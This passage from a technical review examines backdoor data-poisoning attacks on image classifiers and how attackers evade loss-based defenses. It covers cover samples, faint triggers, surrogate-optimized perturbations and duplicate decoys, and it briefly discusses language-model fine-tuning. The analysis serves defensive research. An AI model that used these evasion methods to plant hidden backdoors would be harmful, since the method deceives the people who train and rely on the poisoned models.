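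The two groups measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. A detection rate counts the poisoned images in the isolated set, while the ASR after ABL also reflects what the defense does to the network after isolation. A backdoor that starts out weak, like Adap-Blend's at 76.5%, may fade when the last stage disturbs the network's weights, even if most of the isolated images are clean. In that case clean accuracy would probably drop too, but He and colleagues list only the ASR for this comparison. This explanation is a guess, and the different ABL settings could matter just as much.

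### The effect of the trigger alone

An experiment to isolate the effect of a weaker trigger would need to change only the opacity or the number of fragments, leave out the cover samples, and record the loss after every epoch. The findings on trigger strength in *BackdoorBench* and *Backdoor Learning Curves* come closest, but neither examines random fragments.

Mo and colleagues tested fragments without cover samples, but they measured attack success and detection, not loss. One of the detectors was STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the predicted label becomes less certain. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 97.3% against an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% against slow release.

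Some of that drop may be due to trigger size, which also differed between the two attacks. The ordinary attack used a 6×6-pixel square, which was too small to divide, so for slow release Mo and colleagues switched to a picture covering the whole image. STRIP also doesn't rely on learning speed, so its failure is weak evidence about how early the network learned the fragments.

The most direct evidence about a speed-based defense is in a footnote by Guo and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had reported that their defense, PIPD, stops Adap-Blend. Guo and colleagues found that it does so only when the training set contains no cover samples, though the footnote gives no figures. PIPD starts from the same low-loss ranking as ABL, so without cover samples the network must have learned at least part of the poison early enough for PIPD to build on, even though each poisoned image carried only a faint,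 random part of the trigger.

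## Why do correctly labelled samples with the trigger slow the backdoor?

A network can fit ordinary poisoned samples by learning to label any image with the trigger "cat". Cover samples contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so every update that ties the trigger more closely to "cat" raises the loss on them. Guo and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two training signals and report that it makes the network fit clean images before poisoned ones. Earlier attacks used cover samples for other purposes. The evidence on learning speed comes almost entirely from Adap-Blend, which also weakens its trigger.

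### What the network has to learn instead

The effect of covers should depend on whether any general rule fits all the labels. Suppose the attacker stamps the patch on ships and relabels them as cats, then adds patched frogs and dogs with their correct labels as covers. The rule "a ship with the patch is a cat" fits every image, but the network can apply it only once it recognizes ships, so it would learn the backdoor at about the same time as it learns ships. The loss on the poison could still fall to zero.

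Now suppose the attacker stamps images from every class and decides at random which ones to relabel. Two nearly identical ships with the same patch can then have different labels, and no general rule separates them. As in the toy model, the loss on the poison levels off at 0.69 with equal numbers of covers and poisons, and at 1.10 with twice as many covers. To lower it further, the network has to memorize individual images, which it usually does only after fitting the regular patterns in the data.

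If the loss on poisoned images levels off, the network can appear to learn them after the clean images even if it picks up the trigger in the first epoch. The loss on a clean image drops below 0.69 once the network gives its label a probability above 0.5. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 has usually reached that point on well over half of the clean images, so poisoned images stuck at 0.69 would have a higher loss than most clean ones. The network may therefore learn the trigger early and then stall, which "slow learning" describes only loosely.

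In a clean-label attack, the poisons and covers don't conflict, because a network that ignores the trigger fits both equally well. When Guo and colleagues added covers to Freq, their clean-label attack, it failed almost completely.

### Where cover samples came from

Mo and colleagues call the use of correctly labelled samples with the trigger "laundry", and trace it to *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). That paper started from the observation that an ordinary backdoor depends little on the image the trigger is added to.

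On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues stamped a trigger on 200 images from one class, or 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled them with the target label. The trained network gave that label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. It also gave it to 98.7% of triggered images that belonged to no class, so it had largely learned to respond to the trigger alone.

Several defenses rely on a trigger working on images from every class. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that sends every image to the same label. Tang and colleagues wanted a backdoor that worked on only one source class, so they added covers from other classes. With 2% poison (about 800 images) and 0.1% covers (about 40), the trigger still worked on 97.0% of images from the source class but on only 12.1% of the others. With 1% covers, the rate for the other classes fell to 4.7%. Without covers, similar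 amounts of poison from one class had sent about 60% of all triggered images to the target label.

One cover for every twenty poisons was therefore enough to make the network use the image as well as the trigger. The toy model would not predict this because it has no image content. At that ratio, it gives every triggered image a probability of about 0.95 for the target label. But Tang and colleagues measured where the trigger worked after training, so their results don't show whether the class-specific rule took longer to learn.

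*WaNet* (2021) used correctly labelled samples to make the trigger more precise. Without them, networks tended to learn pixel-level artifacts instead of the warp, and Neural Cleanse exposed the backdoor. In its noise mode, some training images get a randomly altered warp, similar to the trigger but not identical, and keep their correct labels. The trained network classified 93.55% of such CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the true warp still had an ASR of 99.55%. Input-Aware applies the same idea to its generated patterns, so that a pattern made for one image should not activate the backdoor on another.

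Qi and colleagues chose their covers at random. Adap-Blend relabels about half of the images that carry the trigger, and Adap-Patch about a third. The aim was to break up the cluster of poisoned samples by making the network combine the trigger with the image's content.

| Attack | Samples that keep their labels | What fits all the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Other classes with the same trigger | The trigger together with the source class |
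| WaNet | Images with a different warp | The exact warp |
| Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch | A random share of the triggered images | Only memorization of individual images |

Random covers should therefore keep the loss high the longest. Slowing learning was not a goal of any of these three papers, and the measurements of early loss came later.

### The early losses of Adap-Blend

Guo and colleagues trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for ten epochs and compared the losses of poisoned and clean samples. For Adap-Blend, the AUC was below 0.5 at poisoning rates of both 5% and 0.3%, so the network tended to fit clean images first. It tended to fit poisoned images first for the plain patch and Freq, which had no correctly labelled samples with the trigger.

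The speed-based defenses did correspondingly badly. Each pair below gives the share of Adap-Blend's poisoned images that a defense caught, then the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Defense | 5% poison | 0.3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | 0% / 5% | 0% / 5% |
| PIPD | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| ASD | 39% / 51% | 33% / 50% |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 5% / 25% | 8% / 45% |

ABL, ASD and the Victim and Beneficiary method all flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. They therefore did worse than random flagging, which would catch equal shares of both.

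Victim and Beneficiary flags images on which the network becomes confident early, and conflicting labels should prevent that confidence. The result is useful because the method flags so many images. At the 0.3% poisoning rate, it flagged 45% of the clean images but only about 12 of the 150 poisoned ones, so most of the poisoned images must have been outside the part of the data that the network had learned with the most confidence.

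ASD may fail for a different reason. Its last stage treats images as clean if the network learns them late, so it would also accept poisoned images that are learned late.

The network did learn the backdoor in the end. Without a defense, Adap-Blend had an ASR of 82% at the higher poisoning rate and 51% at the lower one. These figures come from tests with the stronger test-time trigger, so they don't show how far the loss on the training poisons eventually fell.

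The results also suggest that covers affect learning order and feature clusters separately. Qi and colleagues found that clustering detected their attacks much more easily when they used 1,000 poisons, even though they increased the covers in proportion. Similarly, a component of Guo and colleagues' defense that flags images whose features lie far from those of trusted images caught 99% of Adap-Blend's poison at the 5% rate and 7% at the 0.3% rate. Yet the AUC was below 0.5 at both rates.

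The toy model offers a possible explanation, because its loss settles at a level that depends on the ratio of covers to poisons, not on their number. This would apply only if the ratio was the same at both rates, but Guo and colleagues don't give the number of covers.

### Covers or weak triggers?

Adap-Blend's training images carry only a faint, random half of the trigger, which could also slow learning. Separating this effect from that of the correctly labelled samples requires testing each with and without the other. Qi and colleagues ran this test for clustering, using 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and SPECTRE, a defense that looks for outliers among the network's features.

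| Training trigger | Covers | Poison that SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 96.4% |
| Faint and partial | None | 67.3% |
| Full | 150 | 28.0% |
| Faint and partial | 150 | 6.9% |

Both changes helped the attacker, but covers helped more. With the weakened trigger, adding 50 covers reduced the share of the poison that SPECTRE removed to 45.3%, and adding 200 reduced it to zero. With Adap-Patch's set of patches, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison without covers and none with them.

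A similar table for early loss would largely settle what slows learning, but neither Qi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues provide one. The closest result in the earlier paper is a test of ABL, also with 150 poisons. Poison made up 0.4% of the roughly 500 images that ABL isolated for Blend and 0.0% for Adap-Blend, a difference of two images. A random draw would have contained one or two poisons, so ABL was already close to chance on Blend, before Qi and colleagues added covers or weakened the trigger.

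BadNets stood out in that test, with about 21 poisoned images among those isolated, while Adap-Patch had none. But the two attacks differ in their triggers as well as their covers.

### Adding covers to a plain patch

In one experiment without the weak trigger, Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with the plain patch, once with covers and once without, and plotted the losses over the first ten epochs. The network learned the backdoor without covers, but when covers were added, the losses of the poisoned samples stayed well above those of the clean ones.

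However, they trained both networks with label consistency verification (LCV), a component of their own defense. LCV first trains the network on 100 trusted images. It then predicts a class for every training image by comparing the image's features with the average features of the trusted images in each class, and trains only on images whose predicted class matches their label. A patched ship image labelled "cat" is therefore used for training only if its features already lead LCV to predict "cat".

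This filter probably magnifies the effect of covers. Early in training the guesses are poor. If they were random, about a tenth of the poisons, or 250 images, would pass the filter. Without covers, these images teach the network to associate the trigger with "cat", so it classifies more patched images as cats and more poisons pass. With covers, the filter also admits some correctly labelled patched images, which weaken that association. As the network gets better at recognizing ships, more covers and fewer poisons pass.

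The loss on the poisoned images can then stay high because the network has stopped training on most of them. In ordinary training, the network would see every poisoned image in every epoch and keep learning to give it the target label.

The experiment shows that covers can matter even when the trigger is a fixed, full-strength patch, so their effect doesn't depend on Adap-Blend's faint fragments. It doesn't show that covers alone would bring the AUC below 0.5 in ordinary training, or that ABL would miss the poison. Testing that would have required training a network on the patch and its covers without LCV, as Guo and colleagues did for the other loss curves.

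### Does PIPD stop Adap-Blend?

The other evidence for the role of covers comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that PIPD stops Adap-Blend only when the attack doesn't use them. Chen and colleagues had reported that PIPD reduced the ASR of one of Qi and colleagues' attacks from 96.46% to 1.19% on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

The two groups may not have tested the same attack. The results in the PIPD paper are for "A-Patch", but Chen and colleagues call it "Adaptive-Blend (A-Patch)" in their appendix and "A-Blend" in their list of settings. They don't mention covers. Their undefended ASR of 96.46% is well above the 82% that Guo and colleagues measured for Adap-Blend with covers. The higher figure would fit either Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend without covers.

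In the tests by Chen and colleagues, ABL and ASD also worked against Adap-Blend, reducing its ASR to 4.77% and 5.37% respectively. Both defenses failed against it in the tests by Guo and colleagues. The two groups' results therefore differ on more than PIPD, and the simplest explanation is that the groups used different poison.

Chen and colleagues left this attack out of their main comparison of how well each defense isolates poison, but included it in a separate test of how well PIPD works when its list of suspected poisons includes clean images. They assembled this list by hand from known poisons and clean images. Even when 80% of the list was clean, PIPD found 99.72% of the poison and wrongly flagged only 0.10% of the clean data. The list held 1% of the training set, so about 100 poisoned images were enough.

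But a hand-made list skips the loss ranking, which is the step cover samples disrupt. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the ranking gave PIPD at most a dozen poisoned images among 2,500 suspects at the 5% poisoning rate, and none at the 0.3% rate. Poisoned images that are learned late can also contaminate the 20% of images with the highest losses, which PIPD uses as its clean reference. If all 2,500 poisoned images were among those 10,000, they would make up a quarter of the reference.

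The test by Guo and colleagues also has a weakness, because they started PIPD from the images that ABL isolated after ten epochs, while Chen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs before ranking the losses. A longer first stage should help against a weak trigger, because the network has more time to learn it. It should help less against covers if the covers keep the poison's loss above ABL's threshold of 0.5. Neither paper reports testing the 200-epoch version on data known to contain covers.

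Missing covers may not explain every case in which a speed-based defense stopped Adap-Blend. ABL also suppressed it in tests by He and colleagues, where Adap-Blend's ASR without a defense was 76.5%. Qi and colleagues report the same ASR for Adap-Blend with covers and 89.0% without them, so He and colleagues may have included covers. The match could also be a coincidence, since the two groups used different networks and numbers of poisoned samples. If He and colleagues did include covers, ABL can sometimes suppress the backdoor despite them, whether or not it isolates the poisoned samples.

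## Can an attacker control the loss curve directly?

Weak triggers and cover samples raise the loss on poisoned images indirectly. An attacker could instead optimize that loss directly, adjusting the pixels of each poisoned image until the image is hard for a network to fit. Three defense papers tested attacks of this general kind, and their defenses stopped all of them. It is unclear whether the defenses worked despite slow learning or whether the attacks failed to slow the victim network's learning of the poisoned images.

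### Designing the poison on a surrogate

The loss on a poisoned image depends on the victim network's weights, which a data-only attacker never sees. Those weights depend on the random starting point, the order of the batches and every other image in the training set. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate network on the same data, measures how its loss responds to small pixel changes, and alters the poisoned images accordingly.

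Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested such an attack on their defense, Trapping and Removing (TR), which trains a small side branch to absorb the backdoor and then deletes the branch. They wrote the attack as a min-max problem. In simplified notation, the surrogate's weights θ and the perturbations δ are chosen to solve

min over θ of [ Σ loss(F(x), y) + Σ max over δ of H(F(x + δ)) ]

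F is the surrogate. The first sum is ordinary training on the whole training set. The second covers only the poisoned images, each with its own perturbation δ. H is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and ln 10, about 2.3, when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. The attacker alternates between updating the surrogate and changing the poisoned images to raise the entropy of its predictions on them. Each pixel value can change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, so the changes are hard to see.

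High entropy keeps the loss high, because a network that spreads its probability evenly also has a loss of 2.3 on the target label. But the loss can also be high when entropy is low, as when a network assigns nearly all its probability to "ship" for a poisoned image of a ship labeled "cat".

### A missing control

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.99% and a clean accuracy of 88.23%. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the poisoned data with TR, the ASR was 0% and clean accuracy was 94.49%. They concluded that the optimized triggers lose much of their effect when a network is retrained from random weights.

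The paper doesn't report what happens when a new network trains on the same data without a defense. The 99.99% almost certainly describes the surrogate, which trained for only ten epochs. Its clean accuracy is well below the 94.50% that undefended ResNet-18s averaged in the same paper after 200 epochs on data from ten other attacks.

The figures before and after the defense therefore come from separate training runs. TR may have removed a working backdoor, or the trigger may have failed on the new network, in which case ordinary training would also have produced a low ASR. Zhu and colleagues' explanation suggests the second possibility. If it is right, the test reveals little about how TR performs against poison that a network learns slowly.

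The description of the attack also doesn't explain what trigger the attacker adds to a new image at test time. Each poisoned training image has its own perturbation, but a backdoor needs some pattern that the network can recognize in images it has never seen.

Zhu and colleagues tested two more attacks on TR, again without an undefended retraining run. One tried to stop the side branch from learning the poison. It worked on the surrogate, where the side branch had an ASR of 55.59% and the main network 99.84%. But when they trained a new network with TR, the side branch still learned the poisoned samples first, and the final ASR was 0.01%. The side branch's early learning is more informative than the final ASR, because it shows that the new network could learn the trigger but that the attack no longer prevented it from being learned early.

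The other attack was designed to give the poisoned images internal features like those of benign images. Its ASR was 80.84% on the surrogate and 1.90% after TR. Zhu and colleagues say it left more of the backdoor in the main network than the other two attacks.

### The attacks on CBD and ASD

The entropy attack follows an earlier one by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, which introduced CBD. They started with images that carried an ordinary trigger from BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Trojan, which uses a small patch that the attacker optimizes on a network. They then added faint noise that raised the surrogate's loss on the target label, and repeated this as the surrogate trained.

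While Zhang and colleagues were optimizing the noise, it raised the loss on the poisoned images. Under ordinary training, the loss on images with the same four triggers was almost zero after several epochs. But the raised curves come from the optimization, when the noise was still changing in response to the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues don't include alongside them a loss curve from a new network trained on the finished images, which would show whether the victim also learned them slowly.

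Without a defense, the four attacks had reported ASRs of 97% to 100% and clean accuracies of 84% to 85%. That accuracy is normal for a fully trained network of this type, so these figures probably come from new networks rather than the surrogate. CBD reduced the ASRs to between 2.57% and 5.19%.

The high ASRs show that the backdoor survived the noise, as expected, since the original patch or pattern was still in the images, but they don't establish that the noise slowed learning. Zhang and colleagues themselves suspect that the noise stopped working once the network was retrained from random weights.

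Results for CBD also vary so much between research groups that a small effect of the noise would be hard to detect. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports an ASR of 85.12% for plain Blend after CBD. With the same type of network and the same 10% poisoning rate, Zhang and colleagues report 2.57% for Blend with the added noise, which was supposed to make the attack harder to stop.

The attack in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* instead aimed for poisoned samples whose loss hardly changes, because ASD's last stage treats the samples whose loss falls least as clean. The size of the gradient determines how far a training step lowers the loss, so the attacker trained a clean model, then looked for a trigger that made the gradients small on poisoned samples and large on clean ones. With the model fixed, the trigger can directly affect only the poisoned samples' gradients,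 because it changes only the images that carry it.

A small gradient usually means a low loss, because the gradient shrinks as the network gives the target label a higher probability. In effect, the attack looks for a pattern that makes a clean network classify images as cats. Such poison might pass ASD's last stage, but ABL would tend to isolate it because its loss would be low from the start. So an attack tailored to one speed-based defense can make the poison easier for another to find.

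Without a defense, this attack had an ASR of 99.8% and a clean accuracy of 94.8%, which is normal for a fully trained ResNet-18. ASD reduced the ASR to 1.4%.

| Defense | What the attacker optimizes | Aim on the surrogate | ASR without defense | ASR with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR | A perturbation for each poisoned image | Uncertain predictions | Not reported (99.99% on the surrogate) | 0% |
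| CBD | Noise added to four ordinary attacks | High loss | 97–100% | 3–5% |
| ASD | A trigger the size of the image | Small gradients | 99.8% | 1.4% |

In all three cases the attacker had the full benign dataset and knew the architecture of the victim's network, but could not interfere once training began. Knowing the architecture is a generous assumption, since someone who uploads a poisoned dataset may not know what network others will train on it. But the people who designed each defense also designed the attack on it, and they had little reason to keep improving an attack that their defense had already stopped.

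### Why slow learning may not transfer

For the attack to transfer from the surrogate to the victim, the trigger must still work and the victim network must still learn it slowly. The undefended results for CBD and ASD show that the trigger can still work on the victim.

The Input-Aware attack is further evidence that triggers designed on one network can work on another. The original attack trains a pattern generator together with the classifier, which requires control over training. To turn it into data poisoning, *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* ran the original attack to get the generator, used the generator to poison a dataset in advance, and trained new networks on that dataset. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100%. However, the generator was not trained to make the poison slow to learn, and the loss on Input-Aware poison falls quickly early in training.

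Slow learning is probably harder to transfer because it depends on a particular stage of training. During optimization, the attacker can adjust each perturbation to the surrogate's latest weights, changing an image again if the surrogate starts to recognize it. The published dataset contains only the final version of each image, which the victim's network sees in every epoch. When the network begins to fit that version, nothing pushes the loss back up.

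The final version may also suit the wrong stage of training, because the attacker adjusted it to a surrogate near the end of its training. It has to confuse the victim's network in the first few epochs, when that network has barely learned any features.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the effect can shrink. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and for a small perturbation the change in loss is about the sum of each pixel's change times the loss's sensitivity to that pixel. Suppose the attacker moves every value by the same amount, always in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. If a share a of those directions also raises the victim's loss, and all pixels matter about equally, the victim's loss rises by

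(2a − 1) × the rise with perfect agreement

With 60% agreement, only a fifth of the effect remains, and with 50%, none does. The three papers don't report how well the surrogate's directions matched those of the victim's network, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Even noise that transfers well might not slow the learning of the backdoor if the patch offers an easy way to fit the label. The clean-label attack CL adds adversarial noise to pictures of cats so that a network finds them harder to recognize and relies on the patch instead. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* rebuilt this attack with noise that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice the limit in the entropy attack. Yet CL had one of the highest AUCs in the measurements by Huang and colleagues, so networks fitted its poisoned samples early.

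The noise in CL targets the cat in the picture, not the patch, so it is not a direct test of loss matching. But it reveals a conflict that any loss-matching attack has to resolve. The perturbation must keep the network from using the trigger early in training, but the network must still learn the trigger by the end. On a surrogate, the attacker can manage this by changing the perturbation as training proceeds, whereas in a fixed dataset the same perturbation has to meet both requirements.

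To settle whether loss matching works, researchers would need to train new networks on the finished poison without a defense and record the attack success rate (ASR) and every sample's loss after each epoch. If the ASR were low, the trigger would have failed to transfer. If the ASR were high but the poison's loss fell early, the trigger would have worked but the networks would still have learned it quickly. A defense that stops the attack would have beaten slow learning only if, without the defense, the ASR was high and the poison's loss did not fall early.

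### Making clean data just as fast to learn

An attacker can also narrow the gap by adding clean samples that the network learns as fast as the poison. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* tests this on its own defense, HARVEY. The attacker replaces some clean images with copies of one airplane picture, all correctly labeled. Because the copies are identical, the network can fit them as easily as it fits images with a fixed trigger.

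The experiments combined the copies with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. HARVEY's F1 score was 72% to 85% without the copies and 53% to 72% with them. The scores were generally lower when "airplane" was also the target label. HARVEY still kept the ASR at 2.57% or lower in every test.

The F1 score fell mainly because HARVEY flagged more clean images, not because it missed many poisoned ones. For BadNets with "airplane" as the target label, the reported scores imply that it flagged about 6,100 clean images, up from about 4,000 without the copies. It still caught nearly all 5,000 poisoned images. It missed the most with WaNet, where about 190 of the 5,000 poisoned images remained in the final training data.

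The main drawback of the copies was lower clean accuracy, which was 88% to 92% with them and 93% to 94% without them. Part of this loss would occur under any defense, because the copies took the place of real training images.

HARVEY can tolerate decoys partly because it doesn't limit the number of suspects, so extra fast-learning images don't push the poisoned ones out. ABL isolates a fixed share of the training set, so 500 copies of one airplane picture could fill all 500 places if they had the lowest losses. ABL's last stage would then unlearn that picture and leave the backdoor largely intact. This is a prediction, because *Two Sides of the Same Coin* tests the copies only against HARVEY and doesn't report how many it used.

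Exact copies are also easy to remove before training. To make filtering harder, an attacker would need varied decoys that are still very easy to learn. However, varied images might be slower to learn because they have less in common.

### What control over training would add

An attacker who runs the training can shape the loss curve much more directly, for example by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows when the average loss on poisoned data falls below the average on clean data. Training then lowers both losses together, and the attacker can relax the penalty near the end to strengthen the backdoor.

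An attacker who runs the training could also control the loss curve by changing the order of the batches. Training code normally shuffles the data, so each batch contains roughly the same proportion of poisoned examples. The attacker could instead hold those examples back until the network has learned most of the clean classes, or spread them thinly over many epochs.

A gradual schedule starts with a faint trigger and strengthens it over time. In the toy model, a quarter-strength trigger takes sixteen epochs to learn instead of one. If the trainer then switches to full strength, the logit quadruples and the loss immediately drops almost to zero. The network was already learning the trigger, but the loss curve shows little of this learning until the switch.

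A data-only attacker can't set this schedule. The attacker could prepare faint and strong versions of the trigger, but the network would train on all of them from the first epoch. Suppose half of the 5,000 poisoned images carry the trigger at full strength and half at quarter strength. In the toy model, the loss on the strong half reaches 0.5 after about one and a half epochs, when the loss on the faint half is still about 1.7. The network learns the strong half nearly as fast as before, and those 2,500 images are five times as many as ABL needs to fill its isolated set. The attacker's alternative is to leave out the strong half, which amounts to training on weak or partial triggers throughout.

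A penalty has the same limitation because it is part of the training objective, not the data. Zhu and colleagues note this limitation in their third attack on TR. The poison was well hidden when a special loss term enforced similarity between features, but the effect was hard to reproduce in training without that term.

An attacker who fully controls training also has little need for a slow loss curve, because whoever receives the finished model has no loss curve to inspect. The attacker instead has to worry about defenses that examine the model's weights, features or predictions.

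Attacks designed for this setting therefore have other goals. Zhu and colleagues mention two that refine the poison while the victim's model trains. IBA is designed to make the backdoor invisible in the network's features, and LOTUS divides the images into groups that the backdoor treats differently. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their main tests because a data-only attacker can't carry them out. *PSBD* (2024) introduces a defense based on how much a model's predictions shift. It also tests an attack with an additional loss term that targets the defense's uncertainty measure, not learning speed.

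### Settings where control is shared

Spreading out the learning could matter most where the attacker controls part of the training and a defender controls the rest, for example when a model trains on new data as it arrives. A supplier of that data could decide when the poison appears, and the ranking would miss any poison that arrived after the isolation step. The defender could repeat the isolation, but by then the model would already know the clean task, so it would no longer be learning the trigger and the clean data from scratch at the same time.

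In federated learning, each participant trains on private data and sends only weight updates to a central server. The server can't see the training samples, so it can't rank them by loss as ABL does. A malicious participant can also change its poison each round according to a schedule. The 2020 attack by Xie and colleagues exploits federated learning differently, by splitting one trigger among several participants. A schedule that introduces the backdoor slowly would have to evade checks on the updates, and it might also fail because honest participants could weaken a faint backdoor between rounds.

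According to Zhu and colleagues, attackers on language models usually plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model on poisoned data. The model already has much of the clean knowledge, so the backdoor stays more separate from it than in image networks trained from scratch. Before fine-tuning starts, a pretrained language model may therefore have a low loss on many clean samples and a high loss on poisoned ones. A defense that isolates the samples with the lowest loss could then collect clean data even if the model learned the trigger quickly. How fast the loss falls might be a better sign of poisoning than its level.

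In some tests, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet data poisoned in the style of BadNets. At a 1% poisoning rate, the backdoor failed in the two smaller models, with ASRs below 0.2%, but reached 97% in the largest. At 10%, it reached at least 97% in all three. The amount of poison needed can therefore depend heavily on the model, but these results were measured at the end of training and don't show how the loss developed.

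The papers on TR, CBD, ASD and HARVEY don't test a schedule in any of these settings, so they don't show whether an attacker with partial control could keep the poison's loss close to that of clean data for many epochs and still end up with a strong backdoor.

Some evidence comes from another form of shared control, in which the attacker supplies a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested ABL and CBD with encoders that could already contain a backdoor, and found "no consistent evidence" that backdoor features were easier to learn than clean ones. When CBD trained its first network for longer, the final ASR fell, but so did clean accuracy, which suggests that the network had mixed the two kinds of features. A plausible reason is that a pretrained encoder supplies useful clean features from the start, so the network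 no longer learns the trigger first. In that case an attacker could narrow the learning-speed gap without designing a special loss curve, and even a clean encoder might narrow it somewhat.

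## What does slower learning cost the attacker?

An attack that a network learns slowly may succeed less often or lower clean accuracy. It may also need more altered images, a more visible trigger at test time, or knowledge of the victim's network. In the published tests, most of the disadvantage comes from cover samples, which lower the attack success rate (ASR) and increase the number of altered images needed. Clean accuracy hardly changes.

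### Attack success without a defense

Guo and colleagues trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 without any defense and measured the ASR. The last two rows come from a separate test in which they added covers to Freq, their clean-label attack.

| Attack | ASR at 5% poison | ASR at 0.3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 100% | 99% |
| Adap-Blend | 82% | 51% |
| Freq | 99% | 69% |
| Freq with covers | 2% | 2% |

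Cutting the number of poisoned images from 2,500 to 150 lowered the patch's attack success rate (ASR) by one percentage point and Adap-Blend's by 31. Guo and colleagues count a backdoor as successful if its ASR is above 50%, so Adap-Blend only just qualifies with 150 poisoned images.

The first two rows overstate how much slow learning weakens an attack, because the attacks also use different triggers. Adap-Blend builds on Blend, which is already weaker than a patch. When Qi and colleagues used 150 poisons for each attack, the ASR was 99.9% for BadNets, 89.0% for Blend and 76.5% for Adap-Blend. The switch from BadNets to plain Blend therefore accounts for nearly half of the drop from BadNets to Adap-Blend.

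The two groups also got different results for Adap-Blend, 76.5% and 51%, though both used 150 poisons. They used different networks, and Guo and colleagues don't give their number of covers. The number of covers alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qi and colleagues still measured 56.5% with 450 covers.

### What covers and weak triggers each cost

Qi and colleagues also measured the ASR when they tested covers and weak triggers separately against SPECTRE. All four versions below used 150 poisons and the full trigger at test time. The last column gives the ASR after SPECTRE removed the samples it flagged and the network was retrained.

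| Training trigger | Covers | ASR without defense | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 89.0% | 5.7% |
| Faint and partial | None | 89.0% | 9.1% |
| Full | 150 | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Faint and partial | 150 | 76.5% | 69.0% |

Weakening the training trigger did not by itself reduce the attack's effectiveness. Adding covers to the full trigger reduced it by 37 points, and making the test trigger stronger than the training trigger restored 24 of those points, about two thirds.

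Qi and colleagues also varied the number of covers while keeping the 150 faint, partial poisons.

| Covers | ASR without defense | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 62.8% |

Every 100 covers lowered the attack's success rate by about seven percentage points on average. With 450 covers, only a quarter of the triggered training images carried the target label, but the full trigger still worked on more than half of the test images.

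Against SPECTRE, using 200 covers was the attacker's best choice and using none was the worst, even though using none gave the highest ASR without a defense. SPECTRE removed none of the poison at 200 covers or more, so adding covers beyond 200 only weakened the backdoor.

In two rows, the ASR was higher after the defense than before it. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the increases may be due to chance. SPECTRE may also have deleted some covers, which would strengthen the backdoor.

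Qi and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment with a speed-based defense, so the number of covers needed to evade ABL is unknown. In the toy model, 65 covers for every 100 poisons keep the loss above ABL's threshold, which would be about 98 covers for 150 poisons. As a rough guess, evading ABL would lower Adap-Blend's ASR by about five points if a real network behaved the same way.

### Why covers ruin clean-label attacks

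Guo and colleagues added covers to Freq to try to break their own defense, PGRL. One of its two components, LCV, can't catch poisoned images that are correctly labeled. The other flags unusual features, and covers can hide poison from it. A clean-label attack with covers should therefore have evaded both, but the backdoor barely formed.

Guo and colleagues explain that clean-label attacks are inefficient even without covers, because networks tend to learn the real features of the class rather than the trigger. Once a network can recognize cats, the poisoned cat images do little to strengthen its response to the trigger, so even a weak effect from the covers can outweigh theirs.

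Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on a triggered cat (a poison) and 0.05 on a triggered ship that keeps its correct label (a cover). Each poison then pushes the trigger's weight up with a force of 0.01, and each cover pushes it down with a force of 0.05. With equal numbers of both, the weight shrinks until the network gives "cat" almost no probability on triggered ships. In an ordinary attack, the poisons would be mislabelled ships, which would strongly counteract the same covers by pushing the weight up harder as it fell.

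The 2% is lower than the 6% that Guo and colleagues measured for the Freq trigger on a network trained without poison. The covers may have taught the network to ignore a pattern that would otherwise make it assign a few images to the target class, but a four-point difference between separate runs is weak evidence.

### Counting the covers

Qi and colleagues argue that covers shouldn't count as malicious, because their labels are correct and they can't implant a backdoor on their own. They therefore compare attacks with equal numbers of poisons, leaving covers out of the count. This is reasonable for judging how hard the poisons are to detect, since more poisons are usually easier to find. But the attacker still has to alter the covers and get them into the training set, so they belong in the poison budget.

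With 150 poisons, Adap-Blend adds 150 covers and Adap-Patch adds 300. Qi and colleagues also ran Blend with different numbers of poisons, and they ran Adap-Patch's patches without covers.

| Attack | Poisons | Covers | Poison budget | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 50 | 0 | 50 | 69.7% |
| Blend | 100 | 0 | 100 | 81.4% |
| Blend | 150 | 0 | 150 | 89.0% |
| Blend | 300 | 0 | 300 | 95.3% |
| Adap-Blend | 150 | 150 | 300 | 76.5% |
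| Adap-Patch without covers | 150 | 0 | 150 | 100.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 150 | 300 | 450 | 98.8% |

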